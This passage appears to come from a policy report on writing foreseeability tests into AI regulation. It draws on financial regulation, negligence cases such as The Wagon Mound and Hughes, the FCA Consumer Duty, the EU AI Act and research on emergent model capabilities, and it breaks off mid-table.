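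For Black, certainty therefore depends less on how precise a text is than on whether firms, regulators and tribunals understand it in the same way. More detail helps up to a point, but then the conditions and exceptions make it harder to say what the text requires in a particular case. AI regulation has had little time to develop this shared understanding. For example, if a regulator's staff privately decide that two weeks of testing is "adequate", developers that talk to them often will learn this, but a new company may not.

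The compliance paradox is that firms may not use the freedom a principle gives them. A firm that doesn't know what the regulator will accept tends to act cautiously and copy other firms. Treating Customers Fairly created a lot of work for consultants, who sold similar systems to many firms. Black mentions anecdotal reports of an "arms race" to buy the latest and most expensive system.

When firms copy each other's ways of complying with a principle, they can more easily predict what the regulator will accept, but copying is a bad way to find unexpected hazards. If five AI developers all buy the same risk assessment template, their assessments will probably have the same gaps, and each developer will be able to point to the other four as proof that its approach was reasonable.

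Firms stop taking a principle seriously if the regulator never punishes anyone for breaching it, but if the regulator punishes every honest misreading, they will demand detailed rules to protect themselves, and those rules will gradually replace the principle. Black thinks regulators should negotiate first and increase the penalties only if the firm still doesn't comply.

A principle is harder to enforce than a rule. If the law gives the size of a factory's fire doors, an inspector can point to the requirement, but a duty to provide "a safe system of work" leaves the factory room to argue about whether it has complied. The regulator needs confidence and political support to have that argument.

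Regulators who rely on principles also need an answer to the charge that they change the rules afterwards. British firms sold unsuitable personal pensions for years without any regulatory action. When the FSA's predecessor ordered them to review those sales, it relied on general requirements to know the customer and give suitable advice. Firms complained that it was judging the past by new standards. The regulator had enough political backing to go ahead, but Black warns that one with less support might not have done so.

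The remaining paradoxes have more to do with communication and the internal workings of firms. Regulators who try to explain a principle in dozens of speeches and guidance papers can leave firms less sure of what it means. A principle also gives a firm's compliance staff more to decide, which can strengthen a good team but overwhelm a weak one. In one survey, 30% of financial institutions named their own board's poor understanding or acceptance of compliance as a significant obstacle.

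Ethics may also suffer, because staff who treat misreading a principle as a risk to manage may start asking what they could get away with. Finally, the approach needs trust between firms and the regulator, which principles can help to build but cannot create where none exists. Black adds that detailed rules do not necessarily avoid these problems.

### A regulator able to argue back

Cristie Ford, a Canadian law professor, supported principles-based regulation both before and after the global financial crisis. In *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (2010), Ford argues that principles failed where no effective regulator backed them. Under a principle, firms work out many of the details themselves because they know their business best. Unless someone challenges what they come up with, the arrangement turns into self-regulation.

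Ford's clearest example comes from the United States, which has a reputation for detailed rules. In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the biggest investment banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. The division in charge of the programme had seven staff for five banks and completed no inspections of them in the eighteen months before one, Bear Stearns, collapsed in March 2008. The banks had overvalued assets that were hard to sell and underestimated the chance of rare, very large losses.

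The FSA had similar problems. The division responsible for Northern Rock and other large retail firms lost about twenty staff between 2004 and 2008, while also taking on new international capital rules and Treating Customers Fairly.

Ford concludes that such a regulator needs enough people, reliable information from the firms, and the expertise to check it independently. It also needs staff who are sceptical of the industry and confident in their own judgement. The FSA planned to hire specialists who could question the banks' mathematical models, which meant competing with the banks for the same people. An AI regulator that wants to hire machine-learning researchers likewise has to compete with the companies it regulates.

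Ford's argument can explain away almost any failure of principles by blaming a weak regulator. Ford does say in advance what makes a regulator effective, and the SEC's seven staff would not meet that description on any reading. But legislators can't assume that the regulator they create will be strong. If principles require more staff and expertise than rules, a government that expects to run a small agency with underpaid staff has a reason to prefer rules.

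Ford accepts rules in some areas, and suggests that capital requirements may be better as simple, fixed limits, at least in the short term. Such limits would save the regulator work and could discourage needless complexity. But banks had already spent years finding ways around fixed capital requirements.

### How banks kept the risk and lost the capital

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners stand to lose before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The 1988 Basel accord, an international agreement, required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, with each asset weighted by its risk. Ordinary loans to companies counted in full, so a bank with $100 of these loans needed at least $8 of capital.

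Suppose the bank sets up a separate company, usually called a conduit, and sells it the loans. The conduit pays for them by issuing commercial paper, which is debt that it has to renew every few weeks or months. Investors worry about what happens if the paper stops selling, so the bank promises the conduit a credit line of 100 to cover that case.

The loans are no longer on the bank's balance sheet, and the capital rule now applies to the unused credit line. To calculate the requirement, the bank multiplies the line by a conversion factor, which is supposed to reflect how likely the conduit is to need the money. The 1988 accord set this factor at zero for lines of up to one year and at 50% for longer ones, so banks preferred lines of just under a year, which they could keep renewing.

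| Where the loans of 100 are | Conversion factor | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| On the bank's balance sheet | none needed | 8 |
| In a conduit, with a line of more than one year (1988 accord) | 50% | 4 |
| In a conduit, with a line of up to one year (1988 accord) | 0% | 0 |
| The same short line under US rules from 2004 | 10% | 0.8 |
| The same short line under the simpler method in the second Basel accord | 20% | 1.6 |

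Suppose the loans lose 5 and the bank has to take them back. With capital of 8 against them, it has 3 left, but with 0.8 it is short by 4.2 and has to find the money elsewhere. The bank might still choose the conduit because the return on capital is higher. If the loans earn 1 a year after costs, the return is 12.5% on capital of 8 and 125% on capital of 0.8.

The bank can also use the freed capital to back more loans in conduits. With a conversion factor of 10%, capital of 8 is enough for conduits holding 1,000 of loans. A 1% loss on those loans would be 10, more than all the capital behind them.

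The credit line contracts usually excused the bank from paying for assets that were already in default. But the paper came due so quickly that investors could generally get their money back before a default was official, which left the bank with the bad loans.

*Securitization without risk transfer* (2013), by Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez, examines who bore the losses on asset-backed commercial paper. The market had reached about $1.3 trillion by July 2007. Only about 2.5% of the paper defaulted from then to the end of 2008, so nearly all the outside investors got their money back. Most of the losses from the conduits that issued it stayed with the banks, and share prices fell further at the start of the crisis for banks that had relied more on conduits. In this case, securitisation, the practice of turning loans into tradable debt, kept the risk in the banks instead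 of spreading it to investors around the world as intended, and mainly reduced the capital the banks had to hold against it.

The study also found an exception in Spain and Portugal, which required the same capital for loans in a conduit as for loans on the balance sheet. Banks there did not sponsor these conduits. This suggests that a better rule could have closed the gap, as Kaplow's defence of longer rules would predict. But it would have closed only that gap, and many Spanish savings banks later got into serious trouble with ordinary property loans.

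A principle might also have worked. The FSA's review recommended that regulation follow "economic substance not legal form". A supervisor applying that to a conduit would have asked who would pay if the loans went bad. The bank would have, so it should have held the full 8% in capital. But British supervisors already had broad principles about risk management before the crisis, and didn't use them for this purpose.

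Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank that failed in September 2008, found an even simpler way around a number in the rules. Banks often raise cash for a few days through a repo, in which they hand over securities and agree to buy them back. Accountants normally treat this as a loan. But the US accounting standard's example of an ordinary repo had collateral of up to 102% of the cash, and Lehman reasoned that if it handed over 105%, it could call the deal a sale.

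Shortly before the end of a quarter, Lehman sold securities in "Repo 105" deals, used the cash to pay off other debts and bought the securities back a few days later. In the second quarter of 2008, the deals removed about $50 billion from its published balance sheet. Lehman could not find a US law firm willing to confirm that the deals were true sales, so it relied on an opinion from a London firm under English law. It had changed the legal form and location of the deals, but its need for the cash stayed the same.

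The conversion factor and the 102% figure have the same weakness as the decibel limit in Korobkin's example. AI developers may be able to exploit a similar weakness wherever a duty depends on a number such as training compute.

### What the crisis can settle, and for whom

Neither detailed rules in the United States nor principles in Britain prevented the build-up of risk. Black calls the financial crisis a "global experiment" in regulatory techniques, all of which failed at least once.

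Comparing Britain and the United States from 2004 to 2007 cannot isolate the effect of how each wrote its rules, because their housing markets, banks and agency sizes also differed. The two systems had a lot in common, including the idea that large banks could measure their own risks, and the same global markets connected their banks. Ford points out that many of the worst problems arose in products and firms that largely escaped regulation, so they provide little evidence about whether a rule or a principle would have worked better.

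The evidence on how regulators and banks behaved is stronger. Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic had too few staff supervising the most important firms, believed what those firms told them, and worked in a political climate that discouraged awkward questions. A bank that could lower its capital requirement by changing a contract usually did so. Neither pattern is specific to finance, and both could easily appear in AI regulation.

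The comparison is less reliable for foreseeing risk. Banks and their regulators had many decades of records on defaults, property prices and bank failures. They could argue about whether a 5% loss was likely, and they still got it badly wrong. There is no loss record for an ability that no AI model has shown before. Northern Rock is a poor test of whether a definition can cope with an emergent capability, because its weakness was visible in its accounts and supervisors could have spotted it with ordinary diligence. The Citigroup trades are a closer parallel, and the regulator acted only afterwards.

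Finance also has capital requirements, a safeguard that AI law lacks. A bank with capital of 8 can absorb a loss of 5 whether the cause is a property crash, a fraud or something nobody has thought of, so the rule gives some protection even against hazards it doesn't name. An AI developer can hold money to pay compensation, but no reserve will undo the release of a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The British government guaranteed Northern Rock's deposits within days, and taxpayers could take over the bank, but no official can recall the copies of a dangerous model once a developer has published it for anyone to download.

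The number of firms also matters. The FSA supervised thousands, so it could compare them, publish examples of good and poor practice, and learn from a failure at one before it spread to the rest. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, and they have been regulated for only a few years, so it is harder to say what a "reasonable" developer does. But having few firms makes one of Ford's conditions easier to meet, because a regulator with five developers to watch could give each its own full-time team. The FSA could never have done that for every firm it supervised.

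## Writing a test of foreseeable risk

Because there are so few AI developers to compare, it is hard to determine what a reasonable one would have foreseen. A foreseeability test for them therefore has to be more explicit. It should specify who must be able to foresee the harm and when, how likely the harm must appear, and how broadly to describe it. If a law says only "reasonably foreseeable", whoever applies it has to decide all of this.

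### Whose foresight, and when

Suppose a developer never tests its model for hacking ability, and a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's computers. If the legal test is what the developer actually foresaw, the developer has a perfect defence because it did not foresee the risk. If the legal test is what the best-informed expert in the world could have foreseen, the developer may be liable for not knowing something a rival had discovered and kept secret.

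Lawyers usually ask about a reasonable or prudent person in the defendant's position. Because the prudent developer is imaginary, a court can decide that such a developer would have run a cheap and obvious test even if every real developer skipped it. But a developer sometimes knows more than a prudent firm would. If its engineers have seen alarming results, it shouldn't escape liability just because most careful firms would have missed them. A good test considers both what the developer knew and what it should have found out.

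Timing matters a lot for AI because developers learn so much about a model after building it. They know little about its abilities before training, more after the first tests, and more again once a million people have used it. If the law judges foreseeability only at public release, it doesn't cover internal use, such as that in the six weeks before the Mythos announcement, and a discovery in the week after release creates no new duty. If it judges the developer by what everyone knew on the day of the harm, the developer answers for knowledge it didn't have when it could still have changed the model. Drafters can avoid both problems by applying the test again at each stage, using what the developer could have known by then.

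### How likely the harm has to look

Almost anything is possible, so a foreseeability test needs a lower limit on probability. In a 1932 case that shaped the modern British law of negligence, Lord Atkin held that an injury had to be probable enough for a reasonable person to anticipate it, and that a remote possibility was not enough. Lord Jenkins quoted the passage with approval in the House of Lords in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963).

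The American judge Learned Hand tied the limit to the stakes. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, describe Hand's 1947 formula as the usual account of reasonable care in American law. A firm is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution it left out, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss.

If a test costs €2 million and the accident it might prevent would cost €20 million, the test is worth running when the probability of the accident is above 10%. If the accident would cost €10 billion, the test is worth running when the probability is above one in 5,000. Few people would call a one-in-5,000 chance "foreseeable" in ordinary speech, and Lord Atkin might have called it remote. A drafter worried about catastrophes should therefore state in the text that the required probability falls as the harm gets worse.

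The formula shows that a developer can't dismiss a very severe hazard just by calling it unlikely, although the formula doesn't supply a value for P.

### Burning oil and an exploding lamp

The choice of description has decided real cases. The crew of the *Wagon Mound*, a ship moored about 600 feet from a wharf in the Port of Sydney, carelessly spilled furnace oil, which drifted to the wharf. Casebriefs' *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock Engineering Co Ltd* recounts that workmen there dropped molten metal onto floating cotton waste, the cotton set the oil alight, and the fire caused serious damage.

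The trial judge found that the defendant didn't know, and couldn't have been expected to know, that furnace oil could burn on water. The dock company itself had argued that the spill must have been petrol because it had caught fire. The oil had also congealed on the company's slipways. That damage was small and predictable, and the company claimed nothing for it.

In a 1921 English case, dock workers let a board fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark, lit petrol vapour and destroyed the ship. Because at least some damage was foreseeable, the Court of Appeal made the charterers pay for all the direct results of the carelessness, foreseeable or not.

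The Privy Council, which heard appeals from Australia, abandoned that rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), usually known as *The Wagon Mound*. The judges held that a careless defendant is liable only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen, remarking that "after the event even a fool is wise." Fire was not that kind of damage, so the negligence claim failed.

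Five years later they heard a second case about the same fire, brought by the owners of two damaged ships. This time the trial judge had found that the ship's officers would have thought a fire possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances. That was enough for the owners to win, because the risk was real and the crew had no good reason to run it.

*Hughes* also involved an unexpected fire. In November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh took a tea break, leaving an open manhole with a tent over it and lighted paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went in to explore. The younger one knocked a lamp into the hole, where some of the paraffin vaporised and exploded, sending up flames about thirty feet high. He fell in and was severely burned. Experts agreed that nobody would have expected a lamp to cause such an explosion.

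The Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim because the explosion was unforeseeable. According to *Remoteness of Damages*, a commentary on the case, the Post Office's lawyer accepted that minor burns were foreseeable but argued that a thirty-foot flame was different in kind. All five judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed. Lord Guest reasoned that an explosion is just one way paraffin can burn someone. Lord Reid added that it makes no difference if the injuries are much worse than anyone would have expected, so long as they are of the expected kind.

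| | Narrow description | Broad description | What the judges used |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Wagon Mound* | Furnace oil burns on water (not foreseeable) | Spilled oil damages a dock (foreseeable) | Narrow |
| *Hughes* | Paraffin vapour explodes (not foreseeable) | A lamp burns a child (foreseeable) | Broad |

If the judges had swapped approaches, the dock company would have won and the boy would have lost. Neither judgment contains a method for choosing between the descriptions. Lord Pearce warned in *Hughes* that too much precision would be unfair to victims, because accidents happen in so many ways, but his warning rules out only the narrowest descriptions.

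Judges in these cases choose how to describe the hazard after the accident, when they know what happened and have only one accident to consider. Under a law like the AI Act, the developer has to choose before release, when it writes its risk assessment. A developer that describes hazards narrowly can write a long and careful assessment that still leaves most of them out.

The two cases also help to separate different kinds of surprise. In *Hughes*, a known hazard, burns from a lamp, came about in an unexpected way. A known hazard can also come earlier than expected. Mythos was a bit of both. If the law requires only the type of harm to be foreseeable, it can cover both kinds of surprise. It has much more trouble with a hazard of a type that nobody had described, and the burning oil in Sydney was close to that.

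### The test that British financial firms use

The Consumer Duty of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has the most detailed foreseeability test among the laws discussed here. Rule PRIN 2A.2.8 requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. The rule is short, so firms have to consult the FCA's *Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022) to find out what it means.

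Harm is foreseeable if "a prudent firm acting reasonably" could have predicted or expected the harmful result. The FCA compares the firm with a prudent one that does the same business with the same product and understands the product's target customers. The test depends on what the firm knew, or should have known, at the time. The FCA gives no minimum probability.

It deals with the level of description by giving examples. One is a customer who can't cancel a product because the process is confusing. Another is a customer who falls for a scam because the firm's scam detection systems are poor. A third is a product that performs badly because the firm never tested it under a range of market conditions. The third is closest to AI because the harm counts as foreseeable on the grounds that a proper test would have revealed it.

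The FCA also covers harm that becomes foreseeable only later. Firms have to review their products regularly and look for signs of new harms in complaints, press reports and the regulator's letters. If they find one, they should act, for instance by changing the product's design, giving customers more support or updating old advice.

How long a firm must avoid foreseeable harm depends on its relationship with the customer. A firm that still provides the product, such as a lender or an adviser on a continuing contract, must do so until the relationship ends. A firm that has no dealings with the customer after a one-off sale doesn't have to address harm that nobody could have foreseen at the time of the sale.

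That distinction would work badly for AI. A developer that runs its model on its own computers has a continuing relationship with its users and can change or withdraw the model when a new hazard appears. A developer that publishes the model for anyone to download may have no relationship with users at all. Copying the FCA's approach would give the second developer the lighter duty, even though it can't recall the copies. An AI law should tie the continuing duty to the model, and require a more thorough search for hazards before publication if the developer won't be able to correct a mistake.

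The FCA doesn't require firms to protect people from a market crash that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, from harm that the firm discovers too late to prevent, or from a risk that the firm reasonably believed the customer had understood and accepted. The last exception makes sense for an investor who buys shares, but it has little place in a law about AI models that can harm strangers, because the hospital in the earlier example never accepted the risk.

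The FCA's *Good and Poor Practice on identifying and rectifying harm* (March 2026) describes a firm that sorts its complaints by cause every month. When complaints surged on a single day, the firm traced them to a system change that had temporarily locked customers out of their accounts. It found no lasting harm and took no further action, which the FCA counts as good practice. Another firm brings together specialists from across the business to check whether a problem with one product could affect others.

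AI developers could easily copy the second practice. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in one model should check its other models for the same ability. The 2026 guidance is less useful when a hazard first appears, because it concentrates on harm that has already reached customers. It does remind firms that they must keep orderly records so that the FCA can check their compliance, and that they should consider how likely and how severe an event is when deciding whether to report it.

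### Investigations and scam complaints

The FCA has mostly enforced the Duty informally. Mortgage Solutions' *FCA opens 11 Consumer Duty probes in three years* (2026) reports that the regulator stepped in 382 times in the last year, with anything from a conversation to formal requirements. *Consumer Duty enforcement is here*, a commentary by the law firm TLT, counts 11 open investigations, up from six, in areas including insurance, pensions and peer-to-peer lending. Several concern whether customers got fair value. Other firms can see from an open investigation what worries the regulator, but it doesn't settle what counts as foreseeable.

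The Financial Ombudsman Service settles individual consumers' complaints against financial firms. Many complaints that involve the Duty are about scams. In a case where a customer had approved the payments, the Ombudsman drew on the Duty, the law and good industry practice to set the standard. A bank may be liable if it ignores information that should have alerted "a prudent banker" to possible fraud, but it must also avoid interfering with payments unnecessarily.

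In another Financial Ombudsman Service case, the detailed rules on reimbursing scam victims didn't cover payments that an RBS customer had sent abroad, but the ombudsman still treated the broader Duty as relevant to them.

In a complaint about Santander, the customer's side argued that the bank had breached its duty to avoid foreseeable harm, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service. They said that if the bank had asked questions at the second payment, the scammers would have had less influence over the customer, who would probably have been more open.

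Everyone involved in these disputes knows that scams exist, and they argue about whether the bank should have spotted a particular one from the information it had. That experience is useful for judging whether an AI developer ignored a warning sign, but it helps little with a type of harm that nobody has seen before.

Firms have also had trouble working out how far the Duty extends. Linklaters' *Consumer Duty centre stage*, another law firm's commentary, notes that the Duty leaves firms significant discretion over how they comply. In a 2026 consultation paper, the FCA reported that some wholesale firms had applied it much more widely than intended, perhaps out of caution, and that this had led to cost and uncertainty.

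### What is foreseeable under Article 3(65)

Point 65 of Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk in one long sentence. A risk has to meet all of these conditions:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
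- The impact is due either to the models' reach or to their "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". These can be effects on society as a whole, on people's fundamental rights, or on public health, security or safety.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the businesses that build products on the model.

In the EU definition, "reasonably foreseeable" applies only to the negative effects, whereas California's SB 53 applies "foreseeable" to the risk as a whole. The EU definition therefore doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the capability. If harm to public security from hacking was foreseeable, a developer can't defend itself by saying it didn't expect its model to learn to find zero-day vulnerabilities. The outcome would be much like *Hughes*, because how the harm comes about doesn't matter.

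Under the alternative about reach, if a model significantly affects the market because so many people use it, nobody has to show that particular negative effects were foreseeable. But there still has to be a risk, which the Act defines by the probability and severity of a harm, so a developer can do little to assess it without some harm in mind.

"Actual" brings in effects that have already happened, however surprising they were, though that is too late for the first victims.

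The condition about the market is odd because, read literally, it excludes a serious violation of fundamental rights unless the violation makes the risk significant for the EU market. A court might well read the condition more broadly, since the sentence also lists public health and society as a whole, but a cautious official couldn't be certain that it would.

The definition leaves open whose foresight counts, when the effect must be foreseeable, how likely it has to be, and how specifically it must be described. "Negative effects on public safety" could be specific enough on its own, in which case almost every dangerous ability has foreseeable effects. Or it could be a heading under which someone still has to name a more specific effect. The Commission would have good reason to argue for the first, broader reading, and a developer facing enforcement would have good reason to argue for the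 second.

### When a firm doesn't look

A test based on what a developer knows can reward ignorance. A developer that spends a month probing its model learns about dangers and has to deal with them, while a competitor that does no testing can claim it didn't know of any. The prudent-firm standard reduces this problem, but the competitor can still argue that a prudent firm wouldn't have known what to look for.

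Under a duty to investigate, the developer is also taken to have known whatever a proper investigation would have found. The FCA has a version of this duty. It accepts that large and small firms collect different amounts of information, but expects all of them to collect enough to avoid foreseeable harm.

It is usually hard to prove what a developer would have found by investigating, but with AI, investigators can run the test later if the developer has kept a copy of the model. The developer should have found a dangerous ability that the old version demonstrates within an hour of routine questions, but has a good defence if testers need three weeks and a trick that somebody discovered only after the accident. Investigators have to be careful, because they know what to look for and the developer didn't.

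### When the judge knows the ending

Knowing that an accident happened makes it seem more predictable than it was, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski tested how much this affects decisions about negligence. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a roughly half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth.

The bridge wasn't in use in winter, but ice or debris could get stuck under it and cause a flood. An operator who could raise it in time would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1 million. By Hand's formula, the city should hire the operator if the chance of a preventable flood was more than 10% a year. The participants heard witnesses testify about water levels, loose boats and ice, and had to estimate that chance.

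| What participants heard | Participants | Decided the city should hire, or should have hired, an operator |
|---|---|---|
| A planning meeting before any flood | 25 | 6 (24%) |
| A trial after a flood | 26 | 15 (57.7%) |
| A trial in which the judge warned about hindsight | 25 | 14 (56.0%) |

The evidence was nearly the same each time. In the version with the warning, the judge asked participants to think of all the ways events could have turned out differently, but this had almost no effect.

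The participants were students who decided alone, without a jury's discussion, and nobody instructed those at the trial about the burden of proof. A trial may also encourage people to look for someone to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the people at the planning meeting may have been the ones who made the mistake, by underestimating the chance of something that hadn't happened yet. But even if so, a city that made the same decision as most of the planning group would probably have lost in court.

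*Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, points out that an accident can also be real evidence about the risk. Suppose the planners think there is a 70% chance that the yearly flood risk is 5% and a 30% chance that it is 15%. Their best estimate is 8%, so they don't hire an operator. A flood in the first winter makes the higher figure more plausible and raises the best estimate to 10.6%. That is above the threshold, though nobody has reasoned badly. The planners' decision was still right, because they didn't have the flood as evidence when they made it.

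Kamin and Rachlinski suggest requiring jurors to write down alternative outcomes on a form, or splitting a trial so that jurors judge the precautions before they hear about the accident. But they doubt that jurors in a split trial could be unaware that something had gone wrong. Jurors would certainly know about a famous AI accident.

A more practical remedy is for the developer to record, before release, which hazards it considered, how likely it thought they were, what it tested and why it dismissed the rest. A judge can later ask whether those reasons were good at the time, instead of imagining what a prudent firm might have been thinking. No experiment here shows that this removes hindsight bias, and a judge who knows the outcome may still find a dismissed hazard obvious. But the record preserves the alternatives the developer was weighing, which people tend to forget afterwards.

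Using records as evidence also gives developers a reason not to write down their worries, because an engineer's note about a hazard will look bad in court. A drafter can reduce this problem by making missing records count against a developer, and by giving some protection to a developer that honestly considered a hazard and had reasonable grounds for dismissing it.

### Can a developer foresee a surprise?

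Developers know that new models sometimes have abilities nobody predicted. A prudent developer might expect the next model to have some unexpected capability without knowing what it will be. If that expectation is enough to make the resulting harm foreseeable, no developer could use surprise as a defence.

This stretches the broad description in *Hughes* too far. If the type of harm is "something bad that we did not expect", every harm is foreseeable and the test no longer limits liability. The Privy Council insisted in *The Wagon Mound* that a court must ask whether the damage that actually happened was foreseeable, and that there is no "liability in the air". Legislators can make developers pay for all harm, foreseeable or not, and there are arguments for doing so, but they should do it openly.

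People who expect a surprise can still have a duty to take precautions, as long as the duty doesn't depend on what the surprise is. The workmen in Edinburgh couldn't have foreseen the explosion, but Lord Morris thought they should have left somebody at the manhole to keep children away. That person would have prevented the explosion as well as the burns and falls that anyone could have predicted.

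An AI developer can take similar precautions by spending some of its testing time on a search with no fixed target, releasing the model to a small group first, watching how people use it, and making sure it can withdraw the model quickly. A developer that skipped these precautions would be in breach even if no harm followed, but one that took them properly would not be in breach if a completely new kind of harm still occurred.

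How much limited release to require depends on how often models turn out to have dangerous abilities that nobody expected. A month is a modest demand if one model in three has such an ability, but if only one in a thousand does, developers will reasonably complain about the delay.

### A model clause

A clause that puts these choices together might read as follows.

1. The developer of a general-purpose AI model must identify every reasonably foreseeable risk of serious harm from the model and reduce it to an acceptable level. It must do so before anyone, including its own staff, uses the model for anything except testing, and again whenever the model or the evidence changes.
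2. A risk is reasonably foreseeable if a prudent developer of similar models would have thought it likely enough, given its severity, to act on. The prudent developer knows what this developer knew and what a proper investigation would have shown at the time.
3. Only the general type of harm has to be foreseeable. It is no defence that nobody foresaw the capability that led to the harm, how the harm came about or how bad it was.
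4. The developer must investigate what the model can do, and must include open-ended testing for abilities it does not expect.
5. The developer must assume that its tests have missed something, and take reasonable precautions that would limit the harm from an ability it has not found.
6. Before each release, the developer must give the regulator a dated record of the hazards it considered, its tests and its reasons for dismissing any hazard. It must keep a copy of each version it releases.

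| Phrase | What it does |
|---|---|
| "including its own staff" | Covers internal use before the public release |
| "whenever the model or the evidence changes" | Creates a continuing duty, even without a continuing customer |
| "a prudent developer of similar models" | Prevents a careless firm from setting its own standard |
| "likely enough, given its severity" | Lets the required probability fall as the harm gets worse |
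| "what this developer knew" | Stops a firm from ignoring its own alarming results |
| "a proper investigation would have shown" | Removes the advantage of not looking |
| "at the time" | Excludes knowledge that came only with the accident |
| "the general type of harm" | Follows *Hughes* and covers surprises of timing and route |
| "assume that its tests have missed something" | Requires some protection against surprises of kind |
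| "a dated record" and "a copy of each version" | Let a judge check the developer's reasoning and repeat its tests |

The clause still relies heavily on judgement. "Acceptable", "proper" and "reasonable precautions" are all open to dispute, and a developer's lawyer could fairly ask how many hours of open-ended testing would be enough. A regulator could publish a minimum number of hours and revise it.

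The phrase most likely to be litigated is "the general type of harm". A drafter could borrow the FCA's method and add a few examples at the intended level of generality, such as a model that helps someone break into computers, without describing the software or the technique. The developer and the regulator could then compare a new hazard with the examples. No example can show what a surprise of kind would look like, so the clause depends almost entirely on paragraphs 4 and 5 to cover such surprises.

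## Estimating which capabilities can be foreseen

The more a developer can predict about its next model, the less the law has to rely on open-ended testing and general precautions. Researchers can forecast a model's average performance quite well before training, but they are much worse at forecasting the particular abilities that matter most for a law on AI risk.

### Smooth averages and sudden jumps

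Researchers often judge a model's general progress by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, another measure of the same result. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure about the next piece of text as someone choosing among four equally likely options.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that loss falls predictably as developers increase computing, data and the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) together. On logarithmic scales, the results lie very close to a straight line over several orders of magnitude. If, hypothetically, each tenfold increase in computing cut loss by 10%, a developer whose model has a loss of 3.0 could expect 2.7 after one increase and 2.43 after two.

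Particular abilities can appear much more abruptly. In GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion version got 8% right, and the full 175-billion version got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher model followed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, but the 280-billion version scored 60%.

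Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's capabilities to predicting the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. A model's loss is an average over an enormous range of text. Three-digit addition is a tiny part of that text, so the loss can fall steadily while the addition score jumps.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called some model abilities "emergent". *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes the idea as a model doing no better than chance on a task until it passes some apparently arbitrary size, and then improving. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps came from how researchers scored answers. If an answer earns credit only when every part is right, steady progress can look like a sudden jump.

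### Ten correct steps

Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its chance of getting each step right is p, and the result of one step doesn't affect its chance on the others, its chance of completing the task is p^10.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task | Chance of seeing no success in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 91% |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 55% |
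| 0.7 | 0.03 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | almost none |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | almost none |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | almost none |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | almost none |

A developer that tests the whole task 100 times will probably see no successes when the model's success rate on each step is 50%, and may well see none at 60% either. Those results give it no reason to expect that the model will later complete the task. If it had scored each step separately, it would have seen the rise from 50% to 60% and could have estimated when the model would start completing the task.

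For a known hazard with recognisable steps, a developer's duty to investigate should therefore include scoring each step, which takes little extra work once the test exists.

The jump in the final score still matters, because harm usually depends on it. A hacker who gets through nine of the ten steps hasn't broken into the hospital's computers. As the model's success rate per step rises from 0.8 to 0.95, it goes from failing the whole attack about nine times out of ten to succeeding more often than not. Snell and colleagues similarly note that in many settings that matter for policy, the result people care about may itself be all or nothing.

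Human help can make a model dangerous sooner, and testers who have the model work alone would miss this. If a skilled criminal can do three of the ten steps, a model with a 0.8 chance of completing each step needs to complete only seven, and its chance of success rises from 0.11 to 0.21.

Changing how answers are scored doesn't remove every jump. Snell and colleagues tested models on MMLU and a set of common-sense questions, using the probability that the model gave to the right answer. This continuous measure should have produced a smooth curve if scoring was the whole problem, but they still saw a sudden improvement. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also concludes, from more recent research, that a careful choice of measure reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it.

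The ten-step model is also simpler than real tasks. An AI system that makes a mistake at step two may get the next eight steps wrong, or it may check its work and recover.

### How far ahead researchers can predict an ability

Snell and colleagues tested whether small models that lack an ability can be used to predict when larger ones will gain it. They used OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, including copies saved at different points in training. On four standard tests, the 3-billion-parameter models scored at or near the level of guessing, while the larger models did better than guessing by the end of their training.

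The researchers gave the small models extra training on examples of each task, a process called fine-tuning. It made the ability appear in weaker models than usual, and more examples moved it to weaker models still. They described the relationship with two equations:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

E = k × (log D)^α + C

Here L is the model's loss, B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. The score stays at B until L falls below E, then rises at a rate set by A. The second equation describes how E changes with D, the number of fine-tuning examples. The researchers estimated k, α and C from the small models, then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to get a prediction for a model without fine-tuning.

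The predictions were accurate on all four tests, falling within 0.1 of the loss at which the ability really appeared. To find out how early the method worked, the researchers then withheld the better small models:

| Test | Computing needed for the ability, compared with the best model used to predict it |
|---|---|
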